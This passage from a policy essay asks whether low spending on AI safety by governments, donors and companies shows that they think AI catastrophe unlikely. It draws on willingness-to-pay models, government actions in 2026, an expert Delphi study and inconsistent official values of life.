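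As in Jones's earlier work on whether to build AI, the limit on immediate risk depends heavily on risk aversion. It is 45 percent when risk aversion is 1, and about 1 in 87,000 when it is 2. The 0.28 percent limit also depends on a less visible assumption, the level of consumption at which being alive is worth nothing. Any such model needs one, and Growiec and Prettner's results match a starting consumption about 47,000 times that level, which puts the level at about a dollar a year. A planner who thinks people already live so far above that level sees almost nothing left to gain from growth. If the level were $1,000 a year, the same formula would put the limit at about 9 percent, close to the 10 percent that Jones's formula gives for the same risk aversion. A developer's stated risk of 10 to 25 percent is above both limits, but by far less than the 0.28 percent figure suggests.

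The planner's willingness to pay depends much less on where the minimum lies. Growiec and Prettner calculate this willingness only for a risk aversion of 1, since more cautious planners would refuse the technology or give up nearly all consumption. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption in every future year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This rises to 93.9 percent if there is also a 10 percent chance of extinction 50 years later. The planner would give up 92 percent to avoid certain extinction after 100 years.

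Their most surprising claim is that the planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year even on the numbers of Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of doom below 0.01 percent. Their calculation uses a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance of delayed extinction, both conditional on AI taking over. But their scenario for LeCun's view gives only a 1 in 200 chance that AI takes over. Allowing for that reduces the payment in their main case from 25 percent of consumption to about 0.14 percent. For Americans this would still be some $27 billion a year, about 15 times the expected philanthropic total for 2026.

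All these payments are for complete safety, which no one offers. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal", but a large willingness to pay shows only that safety would be valuable. To show that society spends too little, they would also need to know how much the next billion dollars could reduce the risk.

### The argument in reverse

Critics run the same reasoning backwards, from spending to belief. Suppose a planner for the United States values each of 340 million lives at $10 million, or $3.4 quadrillion in all. Someone offers her a programme that costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is p, the programme is worth 0.1 × p × $3.4 quadrillion, or $340 trillion × p. She should refuse only if this is less than $1 billion, which means

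p < 1 billion / 340 trillion ≈ 0.000003.

A planner who refuses therefore acts as if the risk were below about 3 in a million. Amodei's lowest figure is 34,000 times higher.

The planner in this example knows that the programme would work. If she thinks it would do less, her refusal is compatible with a much higher estimate of the risk:

| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Highest risk consistent with refusing |
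|---|---|
| one tenth | about 3 in a million |
| one thousandth | about 3 in 10,000 |
| one part in 83,000 | about 2.5 percent |

The last row uses Jones's main assumptions about effectiveness. A planner who shared them could still turn the money down if she believed the risk of extinction was 2 percent, but not if she believed it was 10 percent.

### Why a believer might spend little

A shortage of people may limit how much can usefully be spent on AI safety. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time is the main limit on its grants. Growiec and Prettner cite a count of about 400 people working on alignment worldwide in 2022. Even if there were now ten times as many, 1 percent of American GDP would come to more than $70 million per person each year, which no field could absorb quickly without waste.

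There is better evidence that AI safety research could absorb somewhat more money. In 2026 a new fund housed at Manifund received 581 applications for $1 million in grants. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the fund had enough money for only 33. Larger organisations can also spend more on salaries and computing power, as Redwood Research plans to do with more than $70 million over two years from Coefficient Giving.

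Spending can also lag behind belief, since organisations take time to hire and funders take time to choose what to fund. Philanthropic funding tripled in a single year, which fits this explanation, but the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long been in the field. Most of the increase therefore comes from donors who already took the risk seriously, and there is little sign yet of newly persuaded ones. A lag also doesn't explain OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team, since the company already had the chips.

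Even a donor who fully believes the risk estimate may leave others to pay for reducing the risk, because everyone benefits from a safer world whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a billionaire puts the risk at 10 percent and could cut it to 9 percent for $1 billion. At the usual valuation of about $10 million per life, that percentage point is worth $100,000 to him. If he cares only about his own survival, he will keep his money whether or not he is sincere about the risk.

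This objection is much weaker for a government. The 3-in-a-million figure already counts only lives in the United States. A country of 5 million people that refused the same programme would be acting as if the risk were below 0.02 percent, so even a small state that put the risk at 10 percent should be willing to pay the whole cost alone.

A company has less reason than a government to pay for safety, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside it, but its own value is also at risk. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion at the end of November. If its owners cared only about that money, a $1 billion programme that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth funding at any risk above about 0.8 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, the programme would be worth $13 billion to them. But a company can reduce only part of the total risk by itself, and chips used for safety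 can't be used to keep up with rivals. Outsiders don't know what Anthropic spends on safety or what it has declined to fund, so they can't infer from its budget how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

A 10 percent risk is hardest to reconcile with a government's refusal to spend even a few billion dollars more. At $10 million a life, spending $1 billion is justified if it saves 100 lives in expectation. With a 10 percent chance that 340 million people die, removing one part in 340,000 of the risk would achieve that. Refusing would make sense only if the money were almost completely useless, which is hard to believe while good applications go unfunded. The gap between current spending and 1 percent of GDP is much weaker evidence of inconsistency, because the two-hundredth billion would also have to do some good. The implied probability of 3 in a million is not a credible measure of what anyone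 believes, because it follows only if $1 billion is known to remove a tenth of the danger. A government that has never stated a probability also doesn't contradict any estimate of its own by declining to spend.

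## What government inaction does and does not show

The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have published no official probability of an AI catastrophe, so critics compare what leaders have said about the danger with what they have done about it. By December 2026, the gap between the two was wide in Britain, where the prime minister had warned of a tipping point but had not proposed a law. It was narrower in the United States because the president played down the danger.

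### Words and laws in the United States

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump called AI "almost completely good" apart from "some bad elements" that need careful management. He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Soon after returning to office in January 2025, he had told officials to end his predecessor's measures for regulating advanced models. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a more careful approach since June 2026, when Trump issued an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI. The order lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but developers choose whether to take part.

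The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, is voluntary too. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. A lawyers' summary, Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), describes four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking other systems.
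- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord sets no penalties, gives no official the power to stop a training run or a release, and, as Gan notes, does not address how fast companies develop their models. It may still have some force, since Arnold & Porter warn that a company that breaks its public commitments could face claims for deceptive practices or for misleading investors. The text also says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps". For now, the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this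 preference at the launch.

Some states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's value at the end of November. The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in April would instead limit developers' liability for mass deaths. A White House proposal from March would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

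Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill did not get out of committee, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie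 Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### Europe, Britain and China

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the 2023 extinction statement in her annual address that September. The EU has since passed a binding law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The accompanying code of practice includes loss of control among these risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models, ordering developers to withdraw models from the market, and fining them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even this law does not limit how fast a company may improve its models.

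Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave one of the starkest warnings on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a "tipping point". He said the government's AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. At home, he has created a cabinet committee, which he will chair, and asked companies to be transparent (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). His government has not introduced a bill on frontier AI. It had already rejected a superintelligence ban that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked him to support (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

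Chinese President Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before releasing generative AI to the public if it could sway opinion. These rules are binding, but they mostly concern the content a model may produce, so they are weak evidence of how officials judge the risk of extinction.

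The US and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). That month, senior officials discussed an emergency channel between the two countries for reporting serious AI incidents. The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

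### From little action to little belief

The revealed-belief argument about governments runs as follows:

1. A government that sees a serious risk of mass death will take any measure against it that is worth the cost.
2. Such measures against AI catastrophe exist.
3. Governments have taken few of them.
4. So officials must think that the probability of catastrophe is very low.

This argument is stronger than the version about developers in one respect. A company can say that its rivals would overtake it if it slowed down, but a government can impose the same limits on every company in its territory. The first premise is the weak one because it treats a government as a single agent that has estimated the risk and acts on that estimate.

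Support for strict laws doesn't show how likely a person thinks catastrophe is, either. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders granted that AI might turn out well without safeguards from Congress, but said he would rather be "safe than sorry", according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Someone who reasons this way could support a ban whether they put the risk at 20 percent or 1 percent.

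### Why officials might do little whatever the risk

Government inaction can reveal, at most, the beliefs of the people who had the power to act. British officials and politicians disagree about AI. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute warns of losing control of AI, dozens of legislators want a ban, and ministers have struggled to agree on how far rules should go. If the institute's experts put the risk at 20 percent and the ministers who decide put it at 0.1 percent, policy will reflect the ministers' figure.

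Those people may have no estimate at all. The Financial Times said AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. One commentator thought it took a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute to get him "truly exercised" about it (The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). If both are right, his earlier inaction did not reflect a low estimate, because he had not yet thought much about the question. Studying the question does not always produce an estimate either. The institute calls itself "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

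A country that stops developing AI alone also bears all the losses from stopping while sharing the benefit with everyone else, and the benefit may not last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Given those estimates, a president who put the risk at 20 percent could reasonably refuse to stop alone. But this doesn't explain low spending on safety research, which, if it worked, would be worth funding even for a small country acting alone. It also doesn't explain why audits of American companies are still voluntary.

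Elections give politicians another reason to put off prevention. In a 2009 paper comparing American disaster spending with election results, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although preparation saved far more than it cost. This explanation fits AI less well than it once did. Christiano's 15 percent applies to the next three years, less than a presidential term. Voters have also begun to ask for action. In polling that Sanders cited, 81 percent of Americans said Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI.

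Industry lobbying shaped at least one American measure. A draft of the June executive order provided for 90 days of government access to new models before release, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, according to a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The version he signed allows 30 days. The same administration drafted both versions within weeks, so the cut is better evidence of industry influence than of a change in anyone's estimate of the risk.

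Trump attributed the delay to a different concern, that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead (Newsday, 2026). His administration's AI plan refers to "a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepts that AI needs guardrails but says the country must not "lose our edge" to China (The Week, *Will AI end humanity?*). Someone who considers Chinese dominance nearly as bad as extinction, and much more likely, could oppose limits at almost any stated level of AI risk.

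There is less need to infer Trump's view of the risk from his inaction, because he has said that AI will do "more good than bad". His policy is what one would expect from someone who thinks the danger is modest. Burnham's record is harder to interpret because he has only just begun to treat the risk as urgent. If Britain still has no frontier AI law a year after his warning, ignorance of the risk will no longer explain the delay.

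### Pandemics and asteroids

Governments have published probabilities for some catastrophes, which makes it possible to check whether their preparations matched the risk. In 2015 Britain's National Risk Register put the chance of an influenza pandemic within five years at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2. It warned of 20,000 to 750,000 extra deaths and ranked a pandemic's impact above that of every other civil emergency. The next year, a national exercise called Cygnus found that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic.

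Britain did hold stocks of antiviral drugs, so officials had not ignored the estimate. But the public inquiry into Covid-19 found in 2024 that the country had been ill prepared and had planned for the wrong kind of pandemic, and that much of the work recommended after the exercise remained undone when Covid arrived. Preparing to leave the EU without a deal had taken staff away from that work. An observer who inferred the official probability from these preparations would have guessed far below the published estimate.

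US spending on asteroids also failed to match the estimated danger, rising after the estimate fell. In 2010 the US National Research Council put the expected toll from impacts at 91 deaths a year worldwide, averaged over very long periods. That was lower than earlier estimates, because astronomers had by then found most of the asteroids large enough to cause a global disaster and had seen none on course to hit the Earth. Yet NASA's budget for finding and tracking such objects grew from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, according to the agency's inspector general.

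There were sensible reasons for this. Congress had ordered NASA to find most of the smaller asteroids too, telescopes were a proven way to do it, and a meteor had injured more than 1,000 people in Russia in 2013, which made the danger vivid. Besides probability, spending seems to depend on a clear task, a tool that works and a recent scare. AI safety had none of these three until the incidents of 2026. The American centre that tests AI models receives about $10 million a year, a quarter of NASA's asteroid budget in 2014 and about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Associated Press. This low funding doesn't show that American officials consider AI less likely than an asteroid to cause a catastrophe.

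### What the experts told the Delphi study

A government can also fail by its own standards without disbelieving the stated risk. A critic who makes that charge needs a risk estimate that officials ought to take seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides one based on the judgments of 272 AI experts in 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

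Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

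| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10 percent or more without new safeguards, but only five at that level and none below 5 percent with them. They also held governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI highly responsible for dealing with most of the risks.

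These catastrophes are much milder than those in most p(doom) estimates. The study counted a risk as catastrophic if it led to more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. If a life is valued at $10 million, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 lives, a hundredth of the study's threshold for deaths. A very costly computer failure that killed nobody could qualify. The probabilities also can't be added together, because one event might fall under several headings.

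The panel may have been unusually worried, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk tend to be concerned about it. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that forecasters with a proven record usually give lower probabilities for extreme outcomes. They cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, though those forecasts were for far deadlier events. The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are, which an average does not show.

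### Two standards governments already use

Saeri and colleagues write that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" under many risk management frameworks and would probably require action. They say they use 10 percent only as a reference level for comparing risks, not as an objective threshold. For comparison, Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed in 2001 that the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people be treated as intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

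Ten percent over five years is about 2.1 percent a year, roughly 100 times that limit. Even if only one in ten of the catastrophes the experts have in mind killed 50 or more people, the risk would still be about ten times the limit. The regulator wrote its rule for single industrial sites, not for a technology spread across the world, so AI companies are not breaking it. But a larger possible death toll seems a poor reason for a government to tolerate a higher risk. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that accepting a 10 percent risk of extinction is "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks", such as those from nuclear power.

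The other standard is cost-benefit analysis, which compares what a measure is worth to citizens with what it costs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use it to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they count only their present citizens and use ordinary values for a statistical life. Other writers had justified large spending on prevention by counting the vast number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that a democracy can't base policy on that argument, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

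Shulman and Thornley propose a US programme to guard against AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Among 340 million Americans, that reduction would save 340,000 lives in expectation, at about $1.2 million each. At $10 million per life, the programme would be worth its cost even if it were an eighth as effective as they expect.

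The 0.1-point reduction is Shulman and Thornley's judgement, not a measurement, and only part of it would come from lowering AI risk. A sceptical official could doubt that anyone knows how to achieve it, but she could not reject the programme just because she found a 10 percent risk of extinction from AI far-fetched. Even the much lower estimate that Véliz cites, 0.38 percent by 2100, would mean about 3,500 expected deaths a year in Britain if spread evenly over the years, roughly twice as many as die on the roads.

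A critic who wants to show that a government is breaking its own standards needs only a defensible estimate of the risk and a measure whose benefits exceed its costs. Officials' private beliefs don't matter, and ignorance, lobbying and short electoral terms are no defence. The revealed-belief argument instead concludes that officials disbelieve the warnings, which requires ruling out every other reason for their inaction, and the record of 2026 contains plenty of them.

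The second charge also has a weakness. American agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major rules since 1981, but only when they propose one. A government that proposes nothing never has to do the calculation, so it can fall short of the standard without breaking any law. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that no estimate of extinction risk is reliable enough to use in such a calculation. That is a good reason to distrust a precise answer and to prefer measures that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates. Compulsory audits and working incident-reporting channels are cheap enough to qualify, and they would also help against the cyberattacks that Burnham's government already faces.

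## Inconsistent values of life across government safety programmes

In the early 1990s, Americans spent $236 per year of life saved by screening black newborns for sickle cell disease, and $5.4 million per year of life saved by controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. A fifth of black newborns still went unscreened. The policy researcher Tammy Tengs gave these figures in a 1997 report for the think tank NCPA. The implied value of life in such a decision is the price per life, or per year of life, that would justify it, even if nobody chose that price.

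Because these values differ so much, anyone who infers from a government's refusal to spend that its officials think AI catastrophe unlikely has to assume how much those officials would pay to save a life. Critics who say a government is breaking its own standard also have to specify which standard they mean.

### How much a year of life costs

Analysts calculate a programme's cost per life-year by subtracting any money it saves from its cost, then dividing the result by the years of life it saves. Screening every black newborn would have cost $226,876 a year and saved 961 years of life, or $236 per life-year. Advising pregnant smokers to quit has a cost per life-year below zero because it prevents medical bills that exceed the cost of the doctors' time.

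Most analysts also discount future years. Saving a 35-year-old who then lives to 77 adds 42 years of life. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the last of those years counts as an eighth of a year, and all 42 together count as about 17 years. If it costs $1 million to save this person, each year of life costs $24,000 without discounting and $57,000 with it.

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collects estimates for 587 American measures, from vaccinations to asbestos bans. The original studies had counted costs and benefits in different ways, so Tengs and colleagues set common definitions and revised the published figures where possible. Some measures saved money, while others cost more than $10 billion per life-year saved. The median was $42,000, but medians varied greatly between sectors and between regulatory agencies.

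| Sector or agency | Median cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2.8 million |
| Federal Aviation Administration | $23,000 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | $68,000 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $78,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | $88,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $7.6 million |

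The median EPA measure thus cost about 100 times as much per life-year as the median measure for highways or consumer products.

### What the same money could have bought

Tengs and John Graham asked in 1996 how many more lives the same money could save. They used national figures for 185 of the measures and experts' estimates of how much of the target population each one reached. Together the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have raised that to 1.23 million years and saved about 60,200 more lives annually. Alternatively, the country could have saved the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. This saving exceeds the original budget, presumably because the best measures save more money than they cost.

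Tengs suggested, for example, moving $45,000 a year from emission controls at phosphorus plants to screening newborns. By her cost estimates, this would give up about three days of life and gain 192 years.

Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder". In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling replied that much of the money to be reallocated was not being spent. She found that the EPA had put into force only 11 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. Tengs had said that the study treated just 20 of the 185 as completely unused, so it must have counted as partly in use at least 59 measures that the EPA had not put into force. Tengs answered that some companies might have adopted such controls without a rule, but companies have little reason to adopt such expensive measures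 voluntarily.

Heinzerling also found the same measure listed more than once with very different cost estimates. One estimate for controlling arsenic from glass plants was $2.3 million per life-year, and another was $51 million. More than half of the potential gain in lives came from medicine, and less than 2 percent came from moving money within the EPA's own programmes. The potential gain of 60,200 lives is therefore poor evidence about regulators, although newborns did go unscreened.

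### Morrall's table

A decade earlier John Morrall, an economist at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), had compared federal rules alone. Morrall, in *A Review of the Record* (1986), covered 44 rules, of which 26 were final, 10 were proposals and agencies had rejected eight. His table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations per Life Saved*, became a standard exhibit for critics of regulation. These are some of its entries, in 1984 dollars:

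| Rule | Agency and year | Status in 1986 | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering columns that collapse in a crash | Highway safety, 1967 | Final | $100,000 |
| Air bags or automatic seat belts | Highway safety, 1984 | Final | $300,000 |
| Chloroform and similar chemicals in drinking water | EPA, 1979 | Final | $300,000 |
| Asbestos at work | OSHA, 1972 | Final | $7.4 million |
| Arsenic at work | OSHA, 1978 | Final | $92.5 million |
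| Benzene storage | EPA, 1984 | Rejected | $202 million |
| Formaldehyde at work | OSHA, 1985 | Proposed | $72 billion |

Heinzerling, in *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), objected that many of the costliest rules had never taken effect. All three rules that would have cost more than $1 billion per life saved were only proposals. The median rejected rule would have cost $289 million per life saved, compared with $2 million for the median final rule. Agencies had rejected many of the costlier rules because of their cost, which is evidence that the government was applying a standard.

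Heinzerling also objected to Morrall's arithmetic. He had replaced some of the agencies' risk estimates with lower ones, often assumed that safety rules would prevent only half the accidents they addressed, and discounted future lives at 10 percent a year. The discounting mattered most for cancer, which can take decades to develop. He expected the arsenic rule to save 11.7 lives a year, but after discounting these counted as about 0.35. She calculated that without his changes, all but two of the 44 rules would cost less than $5 million per life saved.

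The legal scholar John Donohue accepted part of this in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (1999). He noted that, leaving discounting aside, her corrections cut the number of rules that cost too much from 22 to 11. But he thought that refusing to discount exaggerated the benefits of regulation as much as Morrall's 10 percent rate exaggerated its costs. Morrall dismissed most of the criticism as mistaken in *Saving Lives* (2003) and reported that wide differences remained among 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001.

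Morrall put the cost of the arsenic rule at $92.5 million per life saved. Reversing the discounting in that figure lowers it to about $2.8 million, or 28 times the $100,000 for steering columns. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the arsenic rule would cost about $8 million per life saved, roughly 80 times as much as the steering columns, and at 7 percent about $33 million, roughly 330 times as much. Most analysts choose a rate in that range, according to OMB's *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health*. A fair estimate of the variation is therefore about a hundredfold difference between these two rules, both of which took effect, rather than Morrall's full range of $100,000 to $72 billion.

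Later rules may have varied less. OMB listed ten rules from 1995 to 2000, chosen because their data were good enough. Among those with a definite net cost, the cost ranged from about $50,000 per life-year for head protection in cars to $1.16 million for workplace limits on a solvent. The estimate for one drinking-water rule ranged from below zero to infinity, because the EPA was unsure whether it would save any lives.

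### Why official values agree and implied values don't

The official values that American agencies place on a statistical life differ far less. According to Geisler (2011), the Department of Transportation used about $6 million in 2010, the Food and Drug Administration $7.9 million and the EPA $9.1 million, so the highest was only one and a half times the lowest. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, now gives $14.2 million, up from $13.7 million a year earlier. The EPA's default, as reported by the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or roughly $12 million at 2025 prices.

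Unlike the other agencies, the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in April 2024 to value children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew that guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to a single value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk (2026).

Britain's transport department values preventing a road death at a little over £2 million, less than a quarter of the American figure. The difference is partly due to method. The department relies on surveys of what people say they would pay, while American agencies rely mostly on the extra wages of workers in dangerous jobs. The Treasury values a year of life in good health at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. NICE, the body that decides which drugs the health service should buy, normally pays much less for such a year. Its limit rose in 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000, following an agreement on medicines with the United States.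 One reason the limit is lower than the Treasury's value is that money spent on one drug is no longer available to treat other patients.

Agencies can share an official value of life and still pay very different amounts per life saved, because the value is only the most an analyst should recommend paying. At $14.2 million per life, an analyst should recommend both a rule that costs $100,000 per life saved and one that costs $10 million. A government that adopts a rule shows that it values a life at no less than the rule's cost per life saved, and a government that refuses one shows that it values a life at no more than that. Requiring the steering columns therefore shows only that the government valued a driver's life at $100,000 or more.

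To prove inconsistency, a critic must find a cheap life-saving measure that was refused and an expensive one that was bought. American medicine paid $158,000 per life-year for heart transplants while a fifth of black newborns went without a test that cost $236, but hospitals, insurers and state governments made those decisions separately. The overall cost of a rule can also hide differences between its parts. Morrall noted that a proposed rule on grain dust would save most of its lives at large export elevators, while most of the expense would fall on small country ones.

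*Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981) compared 57 life-saving programmes and found that changing the value placed on a life, within a broad range, usually did not change the recommendation.

### Reasons to pay more for some lives

Some of the variation comes from the law. Morrall pointed out that American safety statutes require rules to be "reasonable" or "practicable", while several health statutes require nearly absolute protection. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards. An expensive EPA rule may therefore reflect an instruction from Congress, regardless of how much the agency's officials think a life is worth.

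Fairness can also justify spending more per life saved. Workers exposed to arsenic faced a yearly risk of death of 1.8 in 1,000, about 23 times the risk that the steering-column rule addressed. A government may reasonably pay more to protect a few people in great danger than to save the same number of lives by slightly reducing a risk that everyone faces. Consent matters too, because a driver has more control over the danger than someone who breathes polluted air. Many people also dread a slow death from cancer more than a sudden one in a crash. A rule against a poison may also prevent other illnesses and protect wildlife, and the cost per life saved leaves out these benefits.

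A high implied value of life sometimes reflects a high estimate of the risk. Where Morrall used a lower risk estimate than the agency had, the rule appeared to save fewer lives for the same total cost, so its cost per life saved rose. The officials who adopted it may have placed an ordinary value on life but thought the danger was greater than he did.

None of these reasons explains why the newborns were not screened. They had not consented to the danger, the disease was serious, and fairness was a reason to screen them, so at least some of the inconsistency is due to neglect.

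### Reading acceptable risk from what people tolerate

If governments value lives inconsistently, the public's behaviour may offer a better standard. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using it in a 1969 article in *Science*. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of its technologies. An analyst could therefore infer how much risk is acceptable in a new technology from the accidents people already tolerate.

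Starr compared activities by their deaths per hour of exposure and their monetary benefits. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from dangers that others impose on them, such as those of electric power. He also suggested that people judge the risks they choose against the risk of dying from disease, which is very roughly 1 in 100 a year. The limit for an imposed risk would be a thousandth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Hubinger's estimate for AI averages about 1 in 100 a year, a thousand times that limit.

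Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues replied in 1978 that people may tolerate risks they do not want, because they don't know about them or lack a safer alternative. A rule based on past behaviour also preserves the mistakes of past markets and governments. The researchers therefore asked people directly, rather than inferring their preferences from behaviour. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses rated 30 activities and technologies, and judged the current risks of many of them unacceptably high. They wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks, as Starr would expect, but also for risks that were unfamiliar, poorly understood or beyond a person's control.

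Given their objection, the fact that hundreds of millions of people use AI products doesn't show that the public accepts the risk, so it is not a defence of the developers. Refusing to use a chatbot doesn't protect anyone from extinction. Voters who use AI every day can also want it to slow down, and about half of those in the CNBC survey wanted a pause.

### A hundredfold difference in what a refusal implies

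The highest risk of extinction at which a government could consistently refuse a safety programme is

p = cost / (share of risk removed × lives at stake × value of a life).

Dividing the value of a life by 100 multiplies p by 100. The table applies this to the earlier example of a $1 billion programme to protect 340 million Americans, under both the assumption that the programme removes a tenth of the risk and Jones's much more pessimistic assumption.

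| Value of a life | Programme removes a tenth of the risk | Programme removes one part in 83,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | about 3 in a million | about 2.5 percent |
| $100,000 | about 3 in 10,000 | any risk at all |

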